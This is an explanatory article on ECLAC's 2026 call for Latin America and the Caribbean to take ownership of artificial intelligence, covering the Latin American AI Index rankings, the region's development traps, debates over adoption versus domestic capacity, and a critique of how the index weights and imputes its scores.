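# ECLAC's call for Latin America and the Caribbean to take ownership of artificial intelligence

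## What ECLAC said in October 2026

The Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC, or CEPAL in Spanish) is the United Nations body that studies the region's economies and advises its governments. On 20 October 2026, in Santiago, Chile, ECLAC and Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) released the fourth edition of the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA in Spanish). The index scores 20 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to develop, use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). ECLAC also told the region's governments that Latin America and the Caribbean must take greater ownership of AI to deal with their main development problems, which it sums up as low growth, high inequality and weak institutions.

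The central message was that connectivity (the networks and devices that put people online) remains essential but is no longer enough, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Latin America and the Caribbean urged to take ownership of artificial intelligence* (2026), an agency report on the release. Anyone with a phone and a data plan can now open a chatbot, so a country can have many AI users without having done much about AI. ECLAC argues that governments also have to connect infrastructure, data, skilled people, research and public institutions with one another, because without those links access does not lead to innovation or higher productivity.

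ECLAC and CENIA named the region's three largest gaps as computing capacity (the hardware available to build and operate AI systems), the adoption of AI by businesses, and the implementation of national strategies. A shortage of funding is a large part of the implementation gap. Corvalán (2026) reported in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* that AI strategies in the region are advancing faster than their funding. A government can choose to fund its own strategy next year, but it has much less direct influence over whether a small manufacturer reorganises its work around new software, and a small country may never be able to afford advanced computing hardware on its own.

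José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, ECLAC's Executive Secretary, also warned that "passive incorporation may not only deepen dependencies but even expand existing gaps", referring to the region's existing inequalities. By passive incorporation he meant adopting the technology as it arrives, without a strategy for what it should do. The index's scores for national capacity can show that a country has few researchers or little hardware, but not that AI has made the country more dependent or more unequal. Salazar-Xirinachs said "may", so his statement is best read as a judgement about a risk.

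ECLAC sounded more hopeful a year earlier. *Latin America and the Caribbean Accelerate the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its press release for the third edition, led with the finding that the region made 14% of the world's visits to AI services while it had 11% of the world's internet users. Lower down, it included the reservation that people and firms in the region mostly consumed ready-made products that demand little technical skill. Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director, complained at the time that countries showed great interest but "no sense of urgency". The October 2026 message therefore has more continuity with the 2025 one than the headlines suggest, though it leads with what had been a qualification.

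### The technical terms behind the call

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends more on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, than on rules written by a programmer. Developers set the parameters by training the model on a very large number of examples. An automatic procedure gradually adjusts the parameters to bring the model's output closer to what the examples call for. A language model, the kind behind a chatbot, is trained to predict the next piece of a text. Training a leading model from scratch takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months.

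Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished model to compute answers to users' questions. One answer needs very little computation compared with training, but the total becomes large when millions of people ask questions all day. Developers can also train an existing model further on a smaller collection of material, such as a country's laws or its medical records. This usually costs far less than training a new model from scratch, so countries with modest resources can use it to adapt AI to local needs.

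Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images on screens. They suit AI because they carry out many simple calculations at once. A data centre is a building that houses many computers, along with the power, cooling and network links they need. Whoever controls it may be based in another country. For example, a bank in Lima might use a model that a Californian company trained in Texas and runs in a data centre near São Paulo. The company would make decisions about price, access and the model's behaviour in California, even though the servers were in Latin America.

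Raúl Katz, a telecommunications economist and former research director at a Columbia University institute, told the audience at the launch that the region has enough infrastructure to process the inference expected up to about the end of the decade, according to TeleSemana (2026), a telecommunications news site. This seems to contradict ECLAC and CENIA, which had just listed computing capacity among the region's largest gaps. Both statements can be true if the region has enough machines to run models that others have built but too few to train its own or support advanced research. Katz's assessment also depends on a forecast of demand for AI services, which is hard to predict several years ahead.

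### What the other speakers wanted

The launch was a full-day event at ECLAC, where the speakers agreed on the diagnosis but proposed different responses. Ximena Lincolao, Chile's minister of science, focused on industry. Her government is considering how Chile could use its natural resources and mining tradition to enter other parts of the technology supply chain, such as semiconductors. "We should have started earlier", she conceded. Claudia Gintersdorfer, the European Union's ambassador to Chile and its representative to ECLAC, discussed rights and asked how governments can ensure that AI serves people, which she called a political choice and not a utopia. She also cited the EU's experience with regulation and its cooperation with Chile on cybersecurity.

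Soto described AI as part of a computing revolution that began some 80 years ago, TeleSemana reported, and wanted the region to think about how it teaches people to live with it. His colleague Pablo Barceló, a principal researcher at CENIA, said the region was "much more mature" than four years before and scientifically stronger, but still had important gaps. Katz was the most sceptical about existing institutions. He thought the region's main contribution lies in its people, but that universities have not updated their courses and do not produce the professionals that AI development will require. He proposed taking universities outside the big cities and offering short training courses like those that companies such as Google already provide.

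Most of these proposals are compatible, but they compete for the same money. A ministry that spends its budget on semiconductors has less for short courses. One common answer at the launch was cooperation between countries. ECLAC and CENIA listed computing, research, advanced talent and participation in setting international standards as fields in which a single country may not have enough capacity. TeleSemana summarised the conclusion with a football metaphor from the event, saying that AI is a match the region has to play as a team because no country in it can become technologically self-sufficient alone.

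### The institutions and their authority

ECLAC, founded in 1948, is one of the United Nations' five regional commissions. Its staff collect statistics, publish research and advise governments on request. It also brings ministers and experts together and gives them a text to discuss. It recently assembled a commission that presented proposals for how the region could thrive in a "new geopolitical era". ECLAC cannot pass laws or compel governments to follow its advice on AI.

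The Chilean research centre CENIA prepared the 2025 edition of the index and ECLAC collaborated, according to ECLAC's briefing note *ILIA 2025* (2025). The EU–LAC Digital Alliance, a cooperation programme between the European Union and Latin America and the Caribbean, supported that edition, as did several academic, public and private organisations. The first edition, in 2023, set a baseline for how well prepared countries were. The second covered more countries and began to track AI adoption, and the third emphasised adoption and skilled people, according to ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (2026).

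CENIA also has a stake in the subject. It leads the development of Latam-GPT, a language model for the region, which the launch presented as an example of the shared public goods that countries should create. Chile, where CENIA is based, has ranked first in the index every year. These facts do not show that the scores are wrong, but they are good reasons to examine how CENIA calculates them and to treat the case for shared projects as coming from an interested party. Similar caution applies to the remark in the Jamaica Gleaner by Soto, who directs CENIA, that instruments like the index are "no longer a need, they are an emergency".

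The document has modest formal standing. *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026), the volume of country profiles and methods for the previous edition, carries a notice that its text did not go through editorial review. Under the notice, the opinions in the volume are the authors' sole responsibility and may differ from those of the United Nations or of the countries the authors represent. Such notices are routine in UN publishing and do not make the data less reliable, but they mean that nothing in the volume commits a government. Salazar-Xirinachs's words at the launch carry more institutional weight because he heads ECLAC, but they do not bind its member states either.

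ECLAC's work can influence governments in other ways. Ministries can use the scores to argue for a budget, newspapers report which countries have risen or fallen, and ECLAC can present its conclusions at meetings where governments do adopt texts. At the launch, Salazar-Xirinachs mentioned one such channel, the regional digital agenda eLAC, which he described as a platform for coordinating cooperation. Governments adopted a new version, eLAC2028, six weeks later.

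### What "apropiación" means

"Ownership" translates the Spanish *apropiación*. *Cepal dice que la región debe "avanzar en apropiación" de la IA* (2026), published by ABC Color, uses the Spanish news agency EFE's wording from the report, which is that the region must "avanzar en la apropiación" of AI, literally "make progress in the appropriation" of it. A translator has good reason to avoid "appropriation", which in English suggests taking something without permission. In Spanish, especially in Latin American writing on education and technology, *apropiación* often has the more positive sense of people making a tool their own by learning it, adapting it and using it for purposes they have chosen.

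The word "ownership" can mislead English readers. Some may think of legal property and conclude that ECLAC wants governments to nationalise AI companies or buy data centres. Others may think of the management phrase "to take ownership of a problem", which means little more than accepting responsibility for it. The headline "urged to take ownership" also makes ownership sound like a single act, whereas the Spanish phrase describes something a country can do by degrees, from any starting point.

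Salazar-Xirinachs made the idea more specific. *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran la región en inteligencia artificial* (Belaich, 2026) quotes him as saying that the challenge is to increase the region's capacity "to create, capture and distribute the value" that AI generates. These are separate tasks. A software company in Montevideo that sells a crop-monitoring tool creates value. If most of its revenue goes to the foreign supplier whose model it rents, Uruguay captures only a small share of that value. If that share reaches only a handful of people in the capital, the country has distributed it badly. He added that turning the use of AI into productivity requires data, skilled people, management capacity and supportive policies, which is very different from a programme of state purchases.

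By December the economic sense of *apropiación* had become more prominent. One of the documents that ECLAC presented at its ministerial conference in São Paulo has a title that translates as "From connecting to transforming: appropriation of value in the era of artificial intelligence". The title refers to appropriating the value that AI produces, whereas in October ECLAC had spoken of appropriating AI itself. The two aims overlap but are not the same. A public school that adapts a model to teach in Quechua has made the technology its own but may earn nothing from it. A country could also tax foreign data centres and keep part of the value while its people learn very little about AI. ECLAC uses *apropiación* for both aims, so readers have to check which one a proposal would advance.

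Marco Llinás, who heads ECLAC's division for productive and business development, said at the same conference that Latin America needs to be present only in the links of the AI supply chain where it has the greatest competitive advantages, according to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026). He named applications for sectors such as agriculture, and data centres that run on cheap, clean energy. He did not want the region's countries merely to provide the land for those data centres, and argued that they should have some ability to manage the data inside them. Llinás connected this to digital sovereignty, which he defined as a greater capacity for countries to decide for themselves. In practice he meant that governments should know what they are buying and deal with several suppliers to avoid depending on any one of them.

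## Why ECLAC says that using AI is not enough

ECLAC's argument starts with economic problems that are much older than AI. ECLAC's *Overcoming Development Traps in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025), a report that Llinás coordinated for the region's ministers, describes three "development traps". A trap is a problem whose effects help to keep it in place, so time or one good government isn't enough to end it.

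### The three traps

The first trap is a low capacity for growth. The region's economies grew by an average of 5.5% a year between 1951 and 1979, but by only 1.6% a year from 2010 onwards. In 1950 a worker in the region needed 2.5 hours to produce what a worker in the United States produced in one, and by 2023 it took almost 4 hours. The region's productivity rose over that period, but more slowly than that of the United States.

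ECLAC attributes this to the region's reliance on exports of raw materials and goods made with cheap labour, investment below 20% of gross domestic product (GDP), many workers' lack of technical skills, and small firms' low use of advanced technology. The figures have improved little since. ECLAC estimates that the region's economy grew just 0.9% a year between 2014 and 2023, with the slowest creation of formal jobs in six decades (reported in Gómez Goyeneche, *Bajo crecimiento, alta desigualdad y poca gobernanza, los nuevos retos regionales*, 2026). In November 2026 ECLAC added that productivity had been stagnant since 2010 and that the gap with the rest of the world was still widening (reported in Prensa Latina, *Cepal advierte estancamiento de la productividad en la región*, 2026).

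The second trap is high inequality combined with low social mobility, which means that people born poor have little chance of ending up better off. In 2024, 29% of the region's people lived in poverty and 11.2% in extreme poverty. More than 55% worked informally or in low-productivity sectors, which usually means low pay, no social protection and few chances of promotion. Poverty fell in the 2000s, but the region has not continued that progress, and inequality has declined only slightly in recent decades.

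The third trap ECLAC identifies is weak institutions and ineffective governance. Bureaucracy, corruption and a lack of transparency make people distrust the state, and political instability makes it hard for any government to sustain a policy for many years.

Each of these problems makes the others worse. Firms with low productivity pay low wages or hire people informally, so governments collect little tax and have little to spend on schools and social programmes. Children from poor families then leave school without the skills that more productive firms need, which keeps productivity low. Inequality also reduces trust in institutions, and ECLAC argues that this can lead to more corruption. A weak state is less able to raise productivity or reduce inequality.

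Most of these links are plausible, and economists have studied many of them separately. ECLAC shows them in a diagram of three connected boxes but does not estimate how strong each connection is. If weak institutions are the main problem, a government should reform its ministries before it buys technology for them, but if low productivity is, it should begin with firms. ECLAC says governments must address all three at the same time, which is hard to do with limited money and staff.

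### How AI could help, and why it might not

ECLAC believes digital technology, including AI, could help the region with each of the traps. Firms could use it to run production more efficiently, manage their supplies, reach foreign customers and develop new products. This would raise productivity and could make the region less reliant on raw materials, although the ECLAC study cited in the report estimated AI's cumulative contribution at only about 1% of regional GDP by 2030. Health services and schools could use AI to offer more people care and teaching suited to their needs, and new digital jobs could draw workers out of informal ones. Governments could put their procedures online, where citizens and auditors can follow them more easily.

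Salazar-Xirinachs made the same case at a conference in Santiago in March 2025. According to ECLAC's press release on the event, *Artificial Intelligence Is Changing the World* (2025), he added that technology could help governments reduce corruption and waste and involve citizens more in public decisions. But he warned that AI would worsen inequality and exclusion if only a few companies and a small part of society adopted it.

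The condition is difficult to meet because the traps are also obstacles to using AI. A small workshop that cannot get a loan or find trained staff will struggle to adopt AI. A ministry that keeps poor records cannot easily use AI to detect fraud in them. The Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in the region, reached a similar conclusion. ABC Color's *La productividad regional cayó 0,4% anual* (2026) summarises the bank's analysis that AI could raise productivity, but that its effect would depend on whether countries and firms can close gaps in skills, digital infrastructure, investment and institutional capacity. These are nearly the same weaknesses that ECLAC gives as causes of slow growth. AI is therefore unlikely to free a country from the traps unless its government also works on them directly.

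ECLAC insists on connecting infrastructure, data, skilled people, research and institutions. For example, a public hospital network that wants to use AI to help doctors read X-rays needs digital scanners, a reliable connection and patient records in a consistent format. Someone has to test the model on local patients, because a model trained on images from other countries may make more mistakes on them. The health ministry then has to approve the system, pay for it every year and decide who is responsible when it misses a tumour. The network will have spent a lot of money for very little benefit if it has excellent scanners but nobody able to test the model, or good researchers but records that are still on paper.

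ECLAC's publications for the São Paulo conference in December 2026 covered many of these parts. ECLAC presented "From connecting to transforming" with four other documents, listed by 24 Horas, on AI adoption in firms, high-performance computing, a regional framework for digital skills, and progress under the previous regional agenda.

### What a region that only buys may lose

A country could use AI widely and well with foreign products alone. ECLAC says this is not enough because a region that only buys AI may leave much of the money and most of the decisions to its suppliers.

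ECLAC supports this step with figures on who develops the technology. Between 2010 and 2023 Latin America and the Caribbean had 1.2 AI patents per million inhabitants, compared with 60.4 in the United States. In 2023 developers in the United States produced 61 notable AI models, those in China 15, and those in the region one. ECLAC also estimates that the region spends between 0.05% and 0.1% of GDP on AI research and development, against 2.0% to 2.5% in countries such as the United States and China. That last comparison is hard to believe, because American spending on research of every kind, including medicine and defence, was only about 3.5% of GDP in those years, and China's was lower. The gap is certainly large, but the proportions ECLAC gives are probably wrong.

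These counts of patents and models show that others develop the technology, but not who gains from it, because the buyer of a product usually gains too. For example, if an accounting firm in Quito pays a foreign company $30 a month for an AI assistant that saves it $300 of work, the firm keeps $270, most of which stays in Ecuador. If the supplier faces no competition, however, it can raise the price to $200 and take most of the benefit. How much value leaves the country therefore depends on how easily customers can switch to another supplier.

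The loss of control over decisions does not depend on price in the same way. A supplier can withdraw a model, change how it behaves, or decide that a language with few paying speakers isn't worth supporting. A tax office that has built its checks around one company's model would have to retest them all after such a change. This would be a nuisance for an office that uses AI to draft letters, but much more serious for one that uses it to decide which companies to audit.

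El Economista's *América Latina quiere desarrollar IA propia* (2026) reported a related concern from the launch of the index, that a few companies hold most of the resources needed to develop AI, which limits what researchers in the region can do. Specialists from ECLAC, the Inter-American Development Bank and the technology industry proposed that countries share infrastructure and agree on common rules for using data in research. The index report also identifies opportunities for models adapted to the region's languages and economic needs. Dependence is perhaps easiest to see in research, because scientists can study a rented model only as far as its owner allows.

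### Three aims behind one word

A region may seek "ownership" to make the technology its own, keep part of its value, and control critical technology. These three aims call for different policies.

A country may want to use AI for its own priorities, such as shortening waiting lists in public hospitals or giving small farmers better advice. ECLAC comes close to this aim when it urges countries to adapt AI to their local contexts so that it benefits the whole population and not a small elite. To do this, a country needs good local data, people who understand both the problem and the technology, and officials who can specify what they want to buy. It does not need to own the model and could use a foreign one on a modest budget. It could measure success by whether the waiting lists got shorter.

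Keeping part of the economic value depends on industrial policy. Local companies need products or services that customers will buy, preferably customers abroad. La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026) described the December agreement as an effort by the region to stop being only a consumer of technology and begin producing its own value. Governments can help by financing new companies, contracting local suppliers and supporting exporters. They can also tax foreign providers, though the providers may pass the tax on to the local firms that use their services.

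Control over critical technology is more about security than income. A government may want its courts, hospitals or power grid to keep operating if a foreign supplier cuts off service, either by choice or on a foreign government's orders. It might therefore pay for spare computing capacity, keep sensitive records on its own machines, or write contracts that let it move to another supplier. Like insurance, much of this spending would earn nothing in a normal year.

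A policy that serves one aim can hinder another. Requiring companies to store all their data inside the country may increase the government's control, but it can also raise costs for small firms and so slow their use of AI. Buying every public service from the cheapest large provider might quickly improve services for patients and pupils but make the state more dependent on that provider. A national computing centre could give researchers more independence but do nothing for the economy if companies have no reason to use it.

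Many different projects can go under the same heading. Jornal de Brasília's *América Latina perde a chance de usar IA para superar armadilha* (2026) reported ECLAC's view that the region is missing its chance to use AI against low productivity. The article mentioned plans to produce semiconductors in Mexico and to digitalise the economies of Colombia and Chile. A chip factory could bring Mexico export income and perhaps some control over its supplies, but it would not help a Mexican bakery use software. The digitalisation plans might help bakeries in Colombia and Chile while increasing those countries' imports.

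At the launch of the index, Juan Moscoso, a regional sales manager at AMD, proposed a regional system that would give countries without large computing centres access to infrastructure elsewhere, El Economista reported. This could widen access considerably, but it would not make the region independent, because a likely supplier would be AMD itself, an American company that designs the kind of chips these centres use.

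Salazar-Xirinachs's statements in November 2026 indicated his priorities more clearly, with economic value first and control close behind. Romero Cuesta (2026), in *Cepal*, quotes him as saying that governments should direct investment in technology "more towards the productive sector than the academic one" to avoid another lost decade. He thought academics had captured science policy, and wanted less emphasis on publishing papers and more on products the region could export. He also said that autonomy and a degree of competitiveness in science and technology should be a central concern for Latin America.

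They are also somewhat at odds with ECLAC's call in October to strengthen research, among other things. Universities train many of the people companies would need to hire, and a country that wants to test foreign models needs independent scientists to do it. Salazar-Xirinachs may only have meant that researchers should work more closely with firms, but a finance minister could read his remarks as a reason to cut university budgets.

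### Choosing where to take part

Llinás advised the region to be selective about which links of the AI supply chain it enters, which would limit the cost of all this. No country would then have to copy the United States or China. The chain runs from minerals and chips, through data centres and models, to the applications people use at work, and a region that tried to build all of it would spread its money very thinly.

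He was most optimistic about applications. Latin America "could become a power" in creating those that raise productivity in particular sectors, he told the news agency EFE, in remarks carried by 24 Horas. This seems plausible in agriculture. Brazilian and Argentine farmers are large customers with problems that a software company in California may know little about, and a local company can visit the fields. It can build its product on someone else's model and switch to a better one later. But a foreign competitor can rent the same model, so the local company has to rely on its knowledge of farming, its data and its customers.

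Data centres are a less certain advantage. Salazar-Xirinachs, like Llinás, saw an opportunity in clean energy, citing the "enormous demand" for it from the leading powers. But a data centre that uses local electricity to serve foreign customers resembles a raw-material export, and may leave the host country with little beyond some taxes and a few jobs. Giving countries some say over the data in these centres, as Llinás demands, would address part of this worry, although control over data does not by itself bring in much income.

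Llinás also wanted countries to work together on computing networks, which he described as the part of the chain that generates the most income. This is hard to reconcile with his advice to be selective, because the part with the highest income attracts the strongest competitors, and much of what a data centre earns goes to pay for its chips. Shared networks would make more sense as support for researchers and public services than as a business the region expects to do well in. He also made a less expensive proposal, that Latin American governments speak "with a single voice" in international discussions of AI despite their ideological differences. Twenty countries negotiating together could probably get better terms from suppliers than each could alone.

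### Centre and periphery

Since its first years, ECLAC has worried about who keeps the gains from new technology. In 1949, Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist who became its head the following year, argued that the world economy consisted of an industrial centre and a periphery that supplied it with food and raw materials. According to the usual theory of trade, the periphery did not need its own industries, because the prices of manufactured goods would fall as the centre's factories became more productive, and buyers everywhere would benefit.

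Prebisch thought this had not happened. Workers and companies in the centre were strong enough to keep much of the gain as higher wages and profits, so the prices of manufactured goods did not fall as far as they should have. Producers in the periphery had less bargaining power, and the benefits of their improvements tended to go to foreign buyers through lower prices for coffee, copper or wheat. Over time, countries in the periphery had to export more of these goods to pay for the same machine. He concluded that Latin America had to industrialise while still exporting raw materials to pay for equipment.

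Prebisch's influence on the present argument is clear. ECLAC still counts reliance on raw materials among the main causes of slow growth, and its concern about capturing value applies his to software. Many Latin American governments protected new industries with high tariffs in the following decades, with results that also serve as a warning. Some of those industries became efficient, but others charged their captive customers high prices for poor goods. Economists have also disagreed ever since about how steadily the relative prices of raw materials fell.

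AI fits only part of Prebisch's account. His argument depended on producers in the centre keeping the gains from progress instead of passing them on in lower prices. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply in recent years, so customers in the periphery have received much of the benefit. The comparison works better for advanced chips and cloud computing, where a few companies dominate and profits have been high.

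### The case for adoption first

The best argument against ECLAC's emphasis on ownership is that if capable AI keeps getting cheaper, a poor country gains most by using it quickly and widely, whoever made it. Latin Americans benefited a great deal from mobile phones without designing the chips inside them. A government that spends years building its own model may find that a better one is available for almost nothing by the time it finishes. Regional projects such as Latam-GPT face the same risk.

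Open-weight models make the case stronger. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and adapt the models. A ministry can run a model on its own machines and keep confidential records there, and the developer cannot take the copy back. This gives a country some control over critical technology without the cost of training a model from scratch. The country would still depend on others for chips and for newer models, whose parameters developers may choose not to publish.

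Some of the evidence for adopting AI comes from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its head, Mathias Cormann, said that using AI could raise labour productivity in the group's Latin American members by 13% to 53% over the next decade, as ABC Color's *Países latinoamericanos de la OCDE pueden aumentar su productividad* (2026) reported. The range is too wide to be much help in planning a budget, and Cormann was not arguing against ownership. But such a gain could come from imported tools.

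ECLAC's own diagnosis partly supports this argument. It attributes low growth to weak adoption of technology, poor skills, low investment, gaps in infrastructure, fragile institutions and too narrow a range of products. Only the last is a direct reason to produce more technology at home, and a country could improve all the others while importing every model it used. Salazar-Xirinachs told EFE in November that large companies were competitive but small and medium-sized firms were "three or four years behind" in digital transformation and further behind in AI, Romero Cuesta reported. Those smaller firms make up most of the region's businesses. They probably need training, credit and reliable software most urgently, and a regional supercomputer would do little to provide these.

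ECLAC has answered part of this case. In March 2025, Salazar-Xirinachs warned that adoption by a few would increase inequality, so speed alone is not enough if large companies get most of the benefit. In October, he also warned about dependence. The first point is strong, but it concerns who uses AI rather than who makes it, so someone who favours adoption could accept it completely. The second addresses foreign suppliers directly, but he did not say how large the loss might be or which suppliers would cause it.

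Both sides therefore want governments to spend on skills, data and help for small firms, because cheap AI is of little use to a business that does not know what to do with it. They disagree about how much public money should go to computing centres, regional models and chips. The case for that spending is weak where a supplier is easy to replace, but much stronger for hospital records, courts and electricity networks, where a country might have to continue without the supplier at short notice.

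## How the index scores countries

CENIA and ECLAC built ILIA to help governments find out where their countries are weakest, which partly determines whether they should spend first on computers, on training or on their own ministries. For the 2026 edition, they combined 126 measurements, which they call sub-indicators, into one score per country. Some of the choices they made in doing so affect the ranking more than the headlines suggest.

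### The ranking in 2026

Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial*, a news-agency report, gives the scores of the top 13 countries, and Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026* adds those of Paraguay and Jamaica. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) reports only that the other five scored fewer than 35 points.

| Group | Country | Score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneers | Chile | 71.4 |
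| | Brazil | 68.4 |
| | Uruguay | 67.0 |
| Adopters | Colombia | 56.8 |
| | Costa Rica | 56.0 |
| | Argentina | 55.6 |
| | Peru | 52.7 |
| | Mexico | 52.0 |
| | Ecuador | 51.8 |
| | Dominican Republic | 45.1 |
| | Panama | 39.3 |
| | El Salvador | 37.9 |
| | Trinidad and Tobago | 35.5 |
| Explorers | Paraguay | 32.6 |
| | Jamaica | 32.4 |
| | Cuba, Guatemala, Bolivia, Honduras, Venezuela | below 35 |
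| All 20 countries | Regional average | 44.5 |

If the regional average is a simple average of all 20 scores, the last five countries must average about 27 points, well below Paraguay and Jamaica.

In the 2025 edition, ECLAC classes countries with more than 60 points as pioneers and those with 35 to 60 as adopters. The 60-point cutoff falls in a wide gap, with Uruguay ten points ahead of Colombia. The 35-point cutoff is much less meaningful because it separates Trinidad and Tobago from Paraguay, which are 2.9 points apart, while Colombia and Trinidad and Tobago are both adopters despite a difference of 21.3 points.

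The name "adopters" can also mislead, because it describes countries with a middling total score, regardless of how their people and firms use AI. *Colombia se mantiene cuarta en adopción de inteligencia artificial en la región* (Salazar Gaitán, 2026) presented Colombia's place as fourth in AI adoption, but adoption makes up only about a tenth of the score under the 2025 weights.

### What the three dimensions contain

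CENIA and ECLAC divide a country's AI capacity into three dimensions. "Enabling factors" are what a country needs before it can do much with AI, such as internet connections, hardware, usable data and trained people. "Research, development and adoption" covers scientific work, new companies and software, and the use of AI by industry, government and the public. "Governance" covers national strategies, participation in international bodies, and regulation. Each dimension is divided into several sub-dimensions, then into indicators and sub-indicators.

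The weights below come from the methodological annex for the 2025 edition, which Soto and colleagues published in March 2026. Some of the finer weights may have changed for the 2026 edition.

| Dimension | Sub-dimension | Share of total score | Indicators, with their weights inside the sub-dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors (40%) | Infrastructure | 18% | Connectivity 50%, computing 25%, devices 25% |
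| | Data | 10% | Global Data Barometer 100% |
| | Human talent | 12% | AI literacy 40%, professional training 30%, advanced talent 30% |
| Research, development and adoption (35%) | Research | 14% | Research 100% |
| | Innovation and development | 10.5% | Innovation 50%, development 50% |
| | Adoption | 10.5% | Industry, government, generative AI and AI websites, 25% each |
| Governance (25%) | Vision and institutions | 12.5% | AI strategy 50%, involvement of society 25%, institutions 25% |
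| | International participation | 5% | Setting standards 50%, international organisations 50% |
| | Regulation | 7.5% | Ethics and sustainability 50%, personal data 20%, cybersecurity 20%, AI regulation 10% |

Multiplying the weights together gives each indicator's share of the total score. Computing counts for 4.5% and industry's use of AI for 2.6%, only about 7 points out of 100 together, although ECLAC and CENIA named both among the region's three largest gaps in October 2026. A country could be weak in both and still rank high. Industry's share was 6.3% in 2024 but fell in 2025, the edition meant to emphasise adoption, because the team made room for generative AI and visits to AI websites.

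Regulation of AI itself counts for less than 1% of the total score. Ethics and sustainability counts for 3.75%, and part of that depends on how much renewable energy a country has. Venezuela scored only 12.46 for governance in 2025, but it did well on renewable energy.

Much of the data comes from organisations that collected it for other purposes. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, supplies figures on 5G coverage, and SCALAC, an academic consortium, supplies a list of supercomputers. Official statistics on the use of AI are scarce, so Soto and colleagues counted visits to AI websites and activity in mobile apps. They measured demand for training by enrolments in 100 AI courses on Coursera, an online-course platform. This measure leaves out people who learn at a university or on a state training programme.

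ECLAC acknowledged support from Google and Amazon Web Services for the 2025 edition, and the published volume includes case studies of their products. Both companies sell cloud services, and the index has a sub-indicator for the cloud. Readers should know about this connection, although there is no sign that the companies influenced the scores.

An advisory committee of 70 people from 18 countries helped find data and check the 2025 results. Some members work for the governments whose policies the index scores. Costa Rica's members in 2026 included an official from its science ministry (Murillo, 2026, *Costa Rica mantiene quinto lugar en índice regional de IA*). These officials know the local facts better than a researcher in Santiago, but their ministries benefit from a good score.

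### From raw figures to points

The team first adjusts many raw figures for a country's size. It usually divides them by population, but it divides website visits by the number of internet users and course enrolments by the economically active population. Without this step, Brazil and Mexico would lead many counts simply because they are large.

The team then turns each adjusted figure, x, into a score between 0 and 100:

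score = 100 × (x − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The country with the lowest value gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 100. For measurements where less is better, such as the price of broadband, the scale runs the other way:

score = 100 − 100 × (x − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

An indicator's score is the simple average of its sub-indicators. From there upwards, the team uses the weights in the table.

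This method scores each country relative to the others in the index. Canal-AR reported that Argentina has the maximum score, 100, for processing capacity per inhabitant in ordinary computer processors (CPUs). This means that no other country in the index has more per person, but it doesn't show whether Argentina has enough.

One country far ahead of the rest also pushes the others' scores towards zero. The average score for computing in 2025 was only 21.31. For that edition, the team ran out of time to calculate the number of GPUs in three Brazilian computing clusters and left them out. Soto and colleagues argued that this didn't affect Brazil's position because it was so far ahead, which is probably true. But if Brazil had the highest value, including the missing GPUs would have lowered every other country's score on the affected sub-indicators, unless that score was already zero.

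### Missing figures

In 2025, the team estimated at least one missing figure for 24 of the sub-indicators, using multivariate imputation by chained equations. A computer works out how the incomplete measurement relates to others, predicts the missing value from them, and repeats the process several times. The researchers then choose the round at which the estimate has settled and looks consistent with the other data, which leaves some room for judgement.

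Soto and colleagues estimated the number of people using generative AI apps from the time and money users spend on them, which is reasonable. But they estimated missing figures for English ability from total population alone, and there is little reason to expect people in large countries to speak better or worse English than people in small ones.

For some other gaps, the team used the value from the country with the closest GDP per person. Its list puts Venezuela's 2023 GDP per person at $15,944, higher than Mexico's or Argentina's and closest to Costa Rica's. That is several times most estimates for that year and probably dates from before Venezuela's economic collapse. If the team filled any Venezuelan gap this way, it used a value from a much richer country.

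### Argentina's score, worked out

Argentina scored 52.7 for enabling factors, 48.4 for research, development and adoption, and 70.3 for governance in 2026. With the weights from the 2025 annex, its total is:

0.40 × 52.7 + 0.35 × 48.4 + 0.25 × 70.3 = 21.08 + 16.94 + 17.58 = 55.6

This equals the published score. A plain average of the three numbers would be 57.1. The published score is lower because governance, Argentina's best dimension, counts for a quarter of the total instead of a third.

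Murillo reported Costa Rica's scores on the three dimensions as 50.5, 45.0 and 80.5. The same calculation gives Costa Rica 56.08, and rounding can explain the difference from the published 56.0. So CENIA and ECLAC seem to have kept the dimension weights for 2026, or changed them very little.

Costa Rica ranks above Argentina although it scores lower on two of the three dimensions. Its lead of 10.2 points in governance more than makes up for being 2.2 points behind in enabling factors and 3.4 behind in research, development and adoption. The order therefore depends on how much governance counts:

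| Weights (enabling / research, development and adoption / governance) | Costa Rica | Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 35 / 25, as in the 2025 annex | 56.1 | 55.6 |
| Equal thirds | 58.7 | 57.1 |
| 45 / 35 / 20 | 54.6 | 54.7 |
| 50 / 40 / 10 | 51.3 | 52.7 |

Argentina would overtake Costa Rica if governance counted for less than about 21% of the score and the other two dimensions kept the same weights relative to each other. Someone who thinks a country's computers and researchers matter more than its official strategies could easily choose such a weight for governance.

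Colombia could also lose fourth place under different weights. It leads Costa Rica by 0.8 points under the published weights, but with equal weights it would need a governance score of about 74 to stay ahead, assuming its other two scores are close to each other. The three pioneers lead Colombia by enough that modest changes in the weights are unlikely to put any of them behind it.

Soto and colleagues list the weights in the annex but don't explain them there. There may be no correct set of weights, but it would help if CENIA and ECLAC published the range of ranks each country could receive under different reasonable weights. Colombia, Costa Rica and Argentina would then probably share fourth to sixth place, which describes the evidence better than a strict order does.

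### Comparing one edition with another

Salazar Gaitán wrote that Colombia's score had risen by one point since 2025. The regional average rose from 42.98 to 44.5 over the same period, even though Trinidad and Tobago joined the index with a below-average score. The average for the 19 countries in both editions rose by about two points, so Colombia's gain was smaller than average and may not reflect a real change.

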